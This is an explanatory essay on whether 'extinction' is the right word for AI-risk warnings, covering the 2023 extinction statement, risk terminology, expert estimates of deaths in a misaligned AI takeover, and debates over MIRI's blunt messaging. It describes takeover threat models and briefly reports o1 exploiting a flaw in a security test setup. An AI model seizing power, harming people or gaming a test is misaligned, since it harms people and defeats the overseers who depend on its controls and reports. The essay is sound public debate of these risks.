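# Is "extinction" the right word for public warnings about AI risk?

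## The 2023 statement and what its words mean

Some scientists and company heads warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, the death of every human being. Others who also think advanced AI is dangerous prefer to speak of catastrophe, disempowerment or loss of control. Others reject the warning altogether, and some of them call it marketing for the companies that build AI. The best-known use of "extinction" in these warnings dates from 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about "the risk of extinction from AI".

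Arguments about the word "extinction" often mix three questions: whether it is accurate, whether the people who use it mean it, and how it affects listeners. But a speaker may use an accurate word without believing it, and a word that is both accurate and sincere may still put listeners off.

### The sentence and its signatories

The full statement is 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It gives no probability or date, does not explain how AI would cause extinction, and calls for no particular policy. It also does not specify whose extinction, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) makes clear that it means humanity's. In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, spoke of a possible "threat to human existence".

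The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" implies that some such risk exists, and the rest of the sentence presents reducing it as a priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Someone can sign in good faith whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%, but not if they put it at zero and the words carry their ordinary meaning.

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories on the day of release. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award (the best-known prize in computing) for their work on neural networks, signed. So did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta at the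 time, had not signed. The Center noted in its press release that no leader from Meta had.

The signatories came from well beyond computer science. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), as archived the day after publication, divides them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes the philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers, a former president of Estonia, several physicists and the musician Grimes. It also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have long been among the most pessimistic people in the field. Such a varied group probably did not all have the same picture of extinction in mind.

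### How it came about

David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the 2023 statement. Krueger, a machine learning researcher who was then at Cambridge and is now at the University of Montreal, had been pressing the subject of human extinction from AI for a decade. He told the committee that for most of his time in the field it had been "a taboo topic" and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

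Krueger's memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, describes his arrival in Montreal as a master's student in 2013. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, that they looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or that they had not thought about it. Mostly they had not thought about it. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and the others looked at him as if he were crazy. Bengio, one of his supervisors, attributed such fears to reading too much science fiction. About eight years later, Bengio's name was among the first on the statement.

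These are a campaigner's recollections, but Hendrycks described the same silence from a different position, telling Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. The mood outside the field was not much more welcoming. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), a comment piece published that April, opens with a White House briefing at which the press secretary could not suppress her laughter when a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill literally everyone.

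Krueger claims to have initiated the statement, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* describes it as the Center's own writing. The two claims are compatible. According to Roose, the organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then circulated within the major AI companies, where some employees signed it.

Hendrycks also said the statement was kept short to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the nature of specific risks or how to prevent them. He told Roose that the Center had chosen not to attach some 30 proposed measures because a long list "dilutes the message". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published a much longer letter demanding a six-month pause in the development of the largest models. It drew more than 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading AI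 companies.

That explains the statement's length but not its use of the word "extinction". Neither Krueger nor the Center appears to have published a reason for choosing it over "existential risk" or "catastrophe". The closest thing to a reason is an email from Hendrycks, which Vincent quoted in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* for the Australian broadcaster ABC. Hendrycks wrote that the Center had released the statement because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". He added that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction", so he at least meant the word literally. In the preamble to the statement, the Center also said it wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show people who had that concern how many others shared it. If people had been silent about extinction in particular, a milder word would have done little to end that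 silence. That is a plausible motive for choosing the word, but nobody involved has confirmed it.

The Center put "Risk of Extinction" in the headline of its press release but gave the page that carried the statement a milder title, "Statement on AI Risk". In its newsletter a week later, the Center described extinction as one of a variety of risks that included misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation.

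### Five terms and how they differ

Writers almost immediately began using "extinction" and "existential" interchangeably. Roose used "extinction" in his headline and "existential" in his opening sentence. *Existential Risk?*, a sceptical letter in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, used "extinction" to describe the scientists' fear. In its own newsletter, the Center recalled the White House laughing at "extinction risks", then cited a federal research plan that mentions "existential risk" to show that attitudes had changed. The two terms mean different things, as do the other three words in the debate.

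| Term | Meaning | An outcome it covers and the next term does not |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | A risk of extinction or of any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential | Billions of people live on under a world tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow |
| Extinction | The death of every human being, with no survivors | An engineered disease kills the last person on Earth |
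| Catastrophe | Very large harm that people survive; laws set the threshold by counting deaths or damage | A pandemic kills a billion people, and the rest rebuild and govern themselves |
| Disempowerment | Humans survive but permanently lose the power to decide their own future | A few owners of obedient AI systems rule everybody else for good |
| Loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | Covered by none of the terms above: an AI system spreads across the world's servers and does little damage before engineers, after months of failure, find a way to stop it |

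"Existential risk" is the term of art in this list, and it comes from philosophy. Nick Bostrom introduced it in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, for cases in which a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Potential here means everything humanity could still do or become. Ord sorts the ways of losing it into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia.

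Human extinction is always an existential catastrophe under these definitions, because it permanently destroys all of humanity's potential. But an existential catastrophe can also happen without extinction, if people survive and that potential is lost. Under the unending tyranny in the table's first row, there may be more people alive than today, but the futures they might have chosen are closed to them. The term is awkward because an "existential catastrophe" may leave no survivors, while "catastrophe" on its own usually implies that there are some.

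The inclusion also has an exception. Bostrom's wording refers to intelligent life that originates on Earth, and Ord counts any new kinds of moral agents that humans create as part of "humanity". If machines replaced us and built a worthwhile civilisation, every human could be dead without an existential catastrophe in this sense. Krueger reports meeting AI researchers who look forward to this replacement. Most people who hear a warning of extinction would not think that such a successor made the warning false.

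In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected more broadly that calling something a loss of potential requires first deciding which futures are worth having. They argued that the field's standard definitions assume a contested answer, one that prizes technological progress and very large future populations. Bostrom's later work counts permanent stagnation short of technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. That would include a society that stayed small, peaceful and technologically modest for as long as it lasted, which many people would call a good outcome. Cremer and Kemp therefore wanted researchers to study the risk of extinction separately from the ethics of what humanity ought to become.

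"Extinction" works well as a public word in one respect: whether anyone is left alive is a question of fact, so people with quite different ideals can agree on the answer. But the word is precise because it excludes other outcomes. Someone who mainly fears permanent subjugation, but says "extinction" because people know the word, is describing a different outcome from the one they fear.

Krueger himself distinguishes between the outcomes. In an interview with Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he said that the end of humanity was more likely than not on the current course. He also described futures in which "we are not literally extinct, but we are disempowered", perhaps with a much smaller population or with people living as pets or farm animals do now. He added a third possibility, a probably temporary stage in which nobody has lost control of AI but a very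 small number of people hold all the power. It is debatable whether that last case counts as the disempowerment of humanity or only of nearly everyone in it, and the same doubt applies to the table's fourth row.

The terms can also name stages of a single process. In the rogue-AI scenario that Krueger described to Mattila, people lose control of AI systems that work against human interests, and the systems take power. Extinction then quite likely follows, because the systems either kill people directly or make the planet uninhabitable while building computing infrastructure. Krueger (2026) also describes a slower route to extinction. Even people who accept the earlier steps disagree about whether extinction would follow.

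Speakers also don't keep to fixed meanings. In the 2023 press release, Hendrycks listed "disempowerment" as an immediate risk alongside malicious use and misinformation, so he can hardly have meant the permanent condition defined above. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) groups two different warnings under "human extinction". It quoted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had signed the 2023 statement, on an "irreversible loss of control" and the prospect that "most people could die", which falls short of extinction. The other pioneer, Hinton, did speak of human extinction and thought 10% "a not unreasonable estimate" of the risk.

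### Bruce Schneier's signature

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, signed the statement and soon regretted it. On 1 June 2023, two days after it was published, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." The headlines had surprised him. He had taken the statement to mean that AI was a risk like pandemics and nuclear weapons, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and that society could surely spend as much effort on AI as on the others, which he thought a very low bar. "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction,'" he wrote, "and not the relative comparisons."

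Schneier more or less called this careless, but the sentence suggests two different levels of harm. Its first half is about extinction, while its second half gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Most people think of these as terrible but survivable, because the pandemics and nuclear attacks in living memory left survivors. A reader who starts from the examples will take the sentence as a warning of catastrophe rather than extinction.

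That seems to have been Schneier's position all along. In his post, which has "catastrophic" in its title, he says that catastrophic risk from AI and robotics is worth worrying about because these systems act on the physical world and a single flaw can expose every copy of a system at once. He also agreed with the statement's critics Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that more urgent harms should get more weight. He would probably have kept supporting the statement if it had used "catastrophe" instead of "extinction".

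Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, saw "extinction" as the main point of the 22-word statement, whereas Schneier had passed over the word. In *AI #14*, Mowshowitz praised the news coverage for putting the focus "squarely on exactly the right thing: Extinction risk".

Schneier's case shows that a signature doesn't prove the signer believes AI might kill everyone, so the number of signatures is not a count of people who hold that belief. Some signers probably read the sentence loosely, since Hendrycks explained that the Center wrote it for people who disagreed about specifics. But he meant disagreement about the nature of the risks and the remedies, not about whether extinction was possible, so Schneier's disagreement went further than the statement was designed to allow.

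Things besides the wording may have persuaded people to sign. In The Logic's *Doom Inc* (2023), a retired AI researcher in Mexico recalls an email that arrived in late May 2023 from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". The date and the names suggest it was an invitation to sign this statement. If so, the first thing the recipient learned about the statement was who else would be signing it.

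Schneier's case is almost no help in judging how many other signatories shared his reading. He was listed as a notable figure from another field, not as an AI scientist, so he is a poor guide to what the AI scientists thought. The other signatories' silence is also weak evidence, because someone with private doubts about one word has little to gain from a public retraction. Some signatories clearly did mean extinction. Krueger had been warning of it for ten years before he proposed the statement, and Hendrycks repeated the claim in his own words on the day the news broke.

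## Would an AI takeover kill everyone?

The usual explanation of how AI could cause extinction starts with an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) seize effectively all power from humans. People who agree that this would be a disaster disagree about whether anyone would survive. They argue from economics, the way humans treat animals, and guesses about the aims a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task) would have. The percentages they give are based on their own judgment.

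### The argument that nobody would survive

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, imagines a superintelligence that is completely indifferent to people and asks why it wouldn't leave them alone. His first answer is that the AI could probably use the energy and matter in living things to get more of whatever it wants, or get it sooner. He recalls, from a calculation he hadn't redone for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. Asteroids and the sun offer far more, but the AI could use them and still gain from harvesting the biosphere, as long as the harvest yields more energy than it uses.

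The AI could also kill everyone as a side effect. If it enclosed the sun in solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, who disputes much of Soares's argument, thinks it more plausible that very rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate.

Soares adds that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival to the first. Killing people would be easier than watching them forever. Being useful would not protect people for long either. Horse numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and the horses that remain are mostly there because some people like them. By the same reasoning, humans would survive if the AI likes having them around. Soares thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend.

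All of this assumes that the AI would keep expanding rather than settle for a modest share of sunlight. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), argues that companies would replace an unambitious AI with a more profitable one. He cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 in which the software the model was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test set-up, started the software itself and read off the answer. This is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, which is very different from wanting the sun's entire output.

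If an AI had effectively all power and no reason at all to keep people alive, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that everyone would probably die, and even Soares's critics mostly accept this. They dispute that an AI would be totally indifferent to people. After readers objected, Soares acknowledged that his post alone did not show that everyone would probably die. That conclusion also requires AI to be unlikely to care about people, which he asserts in the post but does not argue in depth.

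### The price of sparing people

In a comment under the post, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Most of what the AI would lose by sparing people would come from delay, because it would have to expand its industry slowly enough to keep the Earth habitable. During any delay, the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach. But Christiano thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year, so the AI would lose very little. For comparison, he reckoned that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People willingly spend far more than that on many things, including the environment and gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

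An AI would not spare humans merely because doing so took few resources. Yudkowsky calculates that leaving a gap in its solar collectors so that sunlight still reached the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the energy it could collect. That is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. He can easily afford it, but he won't pay unless he wants to. This is a good answer to people who think the size of the solar system makes humans safe, but a weaker one to Christiano, who argues that even a very faint wish to spare humans would be enough when the sacrifice is so small.

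Such a wish could come from the AI's own preferences. Christiano expects advanced AI to have messy preferences, as humans do, and sees many ways for it to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. The AI might also expect a reward for keeping humans alive. For example, aliens who valued human survival might reward the AI if they met it later. Some researchers also take seriously the idea of acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate still cooperate because each predicts what the other would do in return.

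Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans. But he expects it to replace humans with an improved substitute, which he counts as killing them. A reader of Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) gave only a 1% chance that training would leave an AI with a preference for keeping people alive. The reader argued that developers who could instil real care for humans would probably have prevented the takeover.

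Another reader objected that an agent with a weak preference for something won't necessarily devote even a small share of its resources to it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit money on apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer a world with people to one without, and still give up the people for one more galaxy. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who wrote the notes, replied that he meant a different sort of caring, which makes an agent willing to give up a billionth of what it has, however rich it becomes. He added that even people who try to maximise the total good would mostly refuse to kill everyone on Earth in exchange for a galaxy.

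The only evidence about how a powerful species treats weaker ones comes from humans, and it is mixed. People pay to protect wild animals, but they have also driven many species extinct as a side effect of farming and building. It is unclear how far this applies to AI, which acquires its preferences in a different way.

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%, which is not the same as a 50% chance of extinction. He thought the most likely cause was war between AI systems, because a few days' delay could decide the outcome. He also thought that a fairly weak AI might kill people to win, or that an AI might have some other preference incompatible with their survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a giant data centre. He considered each of these more likely to kill people than pure indifference.

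### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt went further and split the risk by cause. He called his work "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, but it is detailed enough to check. All his figures assume that a takeover has happened. He defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years as a result of the takeover. He counts drastically altering a person without their consent as death, but not scanning a willing person's brain so that they can live on as software.

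Industrial expansion accounts for the largest part of the estimate. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that a small motive would fail. It might fail because the AIs are impatient, because several are racing and any that delayed would fall behind, or because they never get around to such a minor task. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After adjusting for the possibility of a strong motive, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

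He gives another 4% to extinction because the AIs actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them. He adds 5% for the takeover itself, since AIs without overwhelming power might kill people to win or to stay in control. The three figures add up to 24%, or about 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds roughly another quarter of humanity to the expected deaths. Averaged across the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is, about half of all people die.

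The 85% depends heavily on trade. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt said that about 60% of his optimism about a small motive came from trade and 40% from AIs caring for their own reasons. He put the chance that they would care enough for their own reasons at about 35% in one comment and roughly 50% in another. Someone who accepts the rest of his reasoning but gives no weight to payments from aliens or to acausal trade should therefore consider extinction considerably more likely than he does.

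Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic during the discussion. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. If the second figure also refers to industrial expansion alone, as the context suggests, his total for extinction rises from about a quarter to about a third. One reader doubted that anyone knows enough to put numbers on the question. The figures are still useful for showing which assumptions matter, but a difference of ten percentage points between two estimates means little.

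### One belief, three headline numbers

These estimates apply only if a takeover happens. To see how they affect a public warning, suppose the chance of a takeover is 20%, a figure invented to make the arithmetic easy. With Greenblatt's original estimate, the chance of extinction is then 5% (20% × 25%), and expected deaths are 10% of humanity (20% × 50%), or about 800 million people. The chance that humans permanently lose control is 20%, because every takeover has that result whether or not people survive it.

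One person could therefore warn of a 5% risk or a 20% risk without changing their mind, and two people who give those different numbers may agree completely. The 10% is the easiest of the three to misread. It is an average that includes the 80% of cases with no takeover, not a prediction that one person in ten will die.

The numbers are closer together for anyone who expects few survivors. In a reply to Greenblatt, John-Clark Levin (2026) estimated that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. Levin thinks that either very few people would die or nearly everyone would. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose early or decide to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they collapse, and then deaths rise very quickly. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, where about half of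 the crashes that kill anyone kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh what it would lose by sparing people, since current models that defy humans often seem to be hallucinating or playing a malicious character.

Levin's 89% and Greenblatt's 50% may differ partly because they define takeover differently. Levin's overall forecast, which does not assume a takeover, is 29% for extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, 8% for a death toll between 1% and 99%, and 63% for a toll below 1%. He does not show how he gets from these figures to 89%. But if only the first two groups count as takeovers, and half of humanity dies in the second, the result is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or about 0.89. In that case, Levin's figure leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody, while Greenblatt's includes them. On the same reading, 78% of takeovers (29 of 37) end in extinction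 or a tiny remnant.

| Headline, if the chance of takeover is 20% (invented) | Greenblatt's original figures | Levin's figures, as reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 5% | 16%, including a tiny captive remnant |
| Expected deaths, as a share of humanity | 10% | 18% |
| Chance of permanent loss of control | 20% | 20% |

Levin puts the risk of extinction close to the risk of loss of control. Greenblatt puts it much lower, but his 5% is still enough to make the phrase "risk of extinction" accurate. His figures do not support the claim that a takeover would kill everyone.

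### Extinction without a takeover

Neither estimate covers the slower route to extinction that Krueger describes, which doesn't require any AI system to plan or attempt a takeover. The main paper on this route, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Krueger co-authored, argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output and consumer spending about 70%, so companies mostly produce what people want to buy. If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose to those that don't, and money stops flowing to workers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to stop.

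In the milder outcome described in "Gradual Disempowerment", people may be richer than they are today, but their share of economic power shrinks towards nothing. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues write that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", but they give no probability. Disempowerment is the result they argue for at length, and extinction is a possible later stage.

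*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, objects that such scenarios assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That loss of power depends on machines replacing people almost everywhere. If a financial crash or a political revolt stopped AI development halfway, companies and governments would still need people for the remaining work, so people would keep some bargaining power.

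Humans might also use AI to kill each other. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wrote their paper for people who hear warnings of extinction and ask how it could happen. They sort the possibilities by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who: states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or AI itself. With the unintended cases, that makes five categories, and each has a story:

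- **No intent:** machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most of the remaining people starve.
- **States:** countries programme drone fleets to retaliate automatically, and a border violation escalates into a world war.
- **Institutions:** a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen after vaccinating its own staff.
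- **Individuals:** terrorists rehearse a global attack in a simulated world until the plan works.
- **AI:** two AI systems take over, keep the survivors content while they still need them, and then harvest them along with the rest of the biosphere.

Critch and Tsimerman define their categories to cover every case, so the fact that they do is not evidence that any of the stories is likely. They also use "omnicide" more loosely than "extinction", to cover the killing of "all or almost all" humans. In the first three stories, most or almost all people die. The fourth leaves open whether anyone survives, and only the fifth clearly ends with nobody left. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through falling birth rates, which could end humanity without any killing.

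Because of these routes, "extinction from AI" covers more than "extinction from an AI takeover". The 5% in the worked example covers only takeover. To get a total for extinction from AI, someone who accepts the invented 20% and all of Greenblatt's judgments would still have to add something for war, terrorism and gradual disempowerment, and neither paper gives a figure for those.

### Whether the difference matters

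Greenblatt thinks that, on most outlooks, someone who went from 10% to 90% confidence that a takeover would cause extinction should not act very differently. His reason is that even if people survived, they would be powerless and the future would probably be much worse. Levin agrees, despite his much higher estimate. Christiano made a similar point to Soares, saying that the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

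That is a reasonable position for people deciding whether to work on preventing a takeover, but it does not settle what they should tell everyone else. One commenter told Soares that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that if it is false that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, making that claim could frighten people into worrying more than they otherwise would. The commenter compared this to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill 100% of humans.

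Soares rejected the charge. He said that nearly every future he could foresee after a takeover involved something he would call death, and that remote possibilities such as aliens reviving stored copies of people did not require him to qualify the warning. Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on their 2025 book's website that calls it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They seem to believe what they say, so the charge of deception is weak. The charge of overconfidence is stronger, because their certainty depends on the unproven claim that an AI would have almost no motive to spare people.

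Greenblatt has said he prefers to talk about the chances of "violent misaligned AI takeover", where "violent" means that many people die or suffer harm. The phrase fits his view that a takeover would probably kill a great many people and might kill everyone. He can defend it without committing to either outcome or settling how much an AI would give up to keep humans alive. But most listeners would need "misaligned" explained, and the phrase does not cover a slow loss of power in which no AI system ever attacks anyone.

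## Who uses which word, and why

Greenblatt looks for wording that will still be true if some people survive, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president is Soares, tells politicians and the public that everyone will die.

### The case for blunt wording

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It thought politicians would agree only once they understood that misaligned superhuman AI "will kill everyone, including their children".

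Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, and it gave three reasons for refusing. First, many other organisations already gave a watered-down version of the message in public, although many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private. Second, audiences were numb to ordinary politics and noticed when someone was manipulating them. Third, and probably most important in MIRI's view, only the full message would move anyone to take measures as drastic as a worldwide shutdown.

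The point about other organisations holds only while they stay moderate, so it justifies having some blunt speakers but not asking everyone to be blunt. The claims about audiences and drastic measures are predictions about how people react, and MIRI's strategy offered no evidence for them. MIRI did accept that people might dismiss it or stop inviting it in the short term. Bluntness also suits MIRI's aim, whereas someone who only wants companies to publish safety reports can justify that with a much smaller harm than extinction.

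Soares later offered some evidence in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, where he described asking for endorsements of the book he had written with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares had expected a much cooler response. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that a blunt message doesn't put off every serious reader, but MIRI's strategy requires more than that.

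Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book's main claim, as quoted on the forum LessWrong, is narrower than its title because it applies to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. They add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." On the book's website, they compare the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend lifting a vial of poison. In their example, a brilliant doctor might save the friend, but nobody would mention that in the warning.

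People talk that way in an emergency. But everyone agrees that poison kills, whereas Greenblatt and Christiano dispute the chance of surviving an AI takeover. If Greenblatt's estimate is right, the warning is still good advice, but it doesn't accurately describe what would happen.

*The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025) defended the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, against critics who were themselves worried about AI. Raemon pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares had written the same thing for years and clearly believed it, so they were not exaggerating for effect. Yet Raemon was only about 60% confident that everyone would die if someone built the kind of AI the book describes, and about 80% confident that it would be "unrecoverably catastrophic". Raemon also wondered whether a title like "If anyone builds it, everyone loses" would have won wider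 support.

In the comments on *The title is reasonable*, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, took the book to be defending a probability of death above 98%, which he considered unreasonable. He wrote that a figure above 20% would be easy to defend and enough for many of the same conclusions. Greenblatt worried that careful readers who caught one overstatement would dismiss the rest. He also thought the book's title could turn sympathetic employees of AI companies against the cause, and that people who agreed with much of the book would have to add a caveat before supporting it.

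Soares replied that he thought survival was less likely than Greenblatt did, and that he still counted it as death if an AI replaced humans with altered versions of them. That makes the title easier to defend, but most people who read "everyone dies" will not think of that kind of replacement.

A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the book's thesis unproven. It argued that the risk depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. MIRI has also used slightly more careful wording. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction MIRI staff wrote separately from the book, calls human extinction "the expected outcome", which allows for exceptions.

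A new member of MIRI's communications team wrote in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that MIRI wanted to sound "exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants (and no more)". Critics could accept that rule and still object to MIRI's wording. One commenter argued that "if we build it we all die" claims more certainty than experts collectively have, and lets opponents mock the speaker as either foolish or dishonest. A MIRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replied that MIRI gives its own view and does not claim to speak for experts in general. That fairly defends MIRI's honesty, but listeners who know that other experts disagree may still trust it less.

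The book drew public attention despite its title. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recalled that it became an instant bestseller and won praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress. This does not show whether a milder title would have done better.

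### Are the warnings marketing?

The most common charge against company leaders who talk of extinction is that they do it for commercial gain. One version is that they are advertising their products as powerful enough to end the world. The other is that they want regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect them from competitors.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made a version of the advertising charge in March 2023, when they complained that the Future of Life Institute's pause letter exaggerated what AI systems can do. That October, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of trying to capture their regulators.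 In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

The suspicion had some basis. Two weeks before the 2023 statement, Altman had told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. A large company can pay for lawyers and safety tests much more easily than a start-up. But in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. That counts against the idea that it wanted any regulation it could get, though it also makes Altman's earlier appeal look less wholehearted. LeCun's employer, Meta, had a commercial interest too, because it gave its models away and stood to lose from strict licensing.

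Defenders of the warnings reply that most signatories of the 2023 statement were academics, not company heads. Krueger, who says he initiated the statement, was one of the academics. This makes it unlikely that companies invented the warning, but it does not show why their leaders signed. Hinton answered Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. Others have called for measures that would hurt the companies. MIRI wants a worldwide shutdown, which is hard to explain as an attempt to help companies sell more AI. Christiano has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he said of AI companies' work to improve their algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

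People in the industry reportedly sound less frightened in public than in private. If the warnings were mainly marketing, the opposite would probably be true. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. MIRI says much the same about the staff of advocacy organisations. Both have a stake in the debate and describe conversations that nobody else can check, but their accounts agree with that of Hendrycks, who said in 2023 that industry leaders had until then voiced their concerns only in private.

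Soares thinks mild wording encourages suspicions of regulatory capture. In "A case for courage", he quotes J.D. Vance, now the US vice-president, who warned that regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents". Soares took such remarks as a sign that politicians saw SB 1047 as an attempt to capture an ordinary industry, not as a response to a risk of extinction. He did not blame them, and asked why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose a bill that mostly required annual reports.

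A speaker's motive affects how far to trust them, but not whether the warning is true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. A sceptic who ignores everything company heads say about extinction still has to answer Soares's and Christiano's arguments about what a powerful AI would do. Coxon's decision to give up his job is good evidence that he meant what he said, but no evidence that he was right.

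### The warnings of September 2026

Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. When he announced his resignation on 8 September, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduced his opening post and the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic.

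Coxon and Hubinger made different claims. Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He gave no probability in the posts that Maxwell quotes. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, not 2030.

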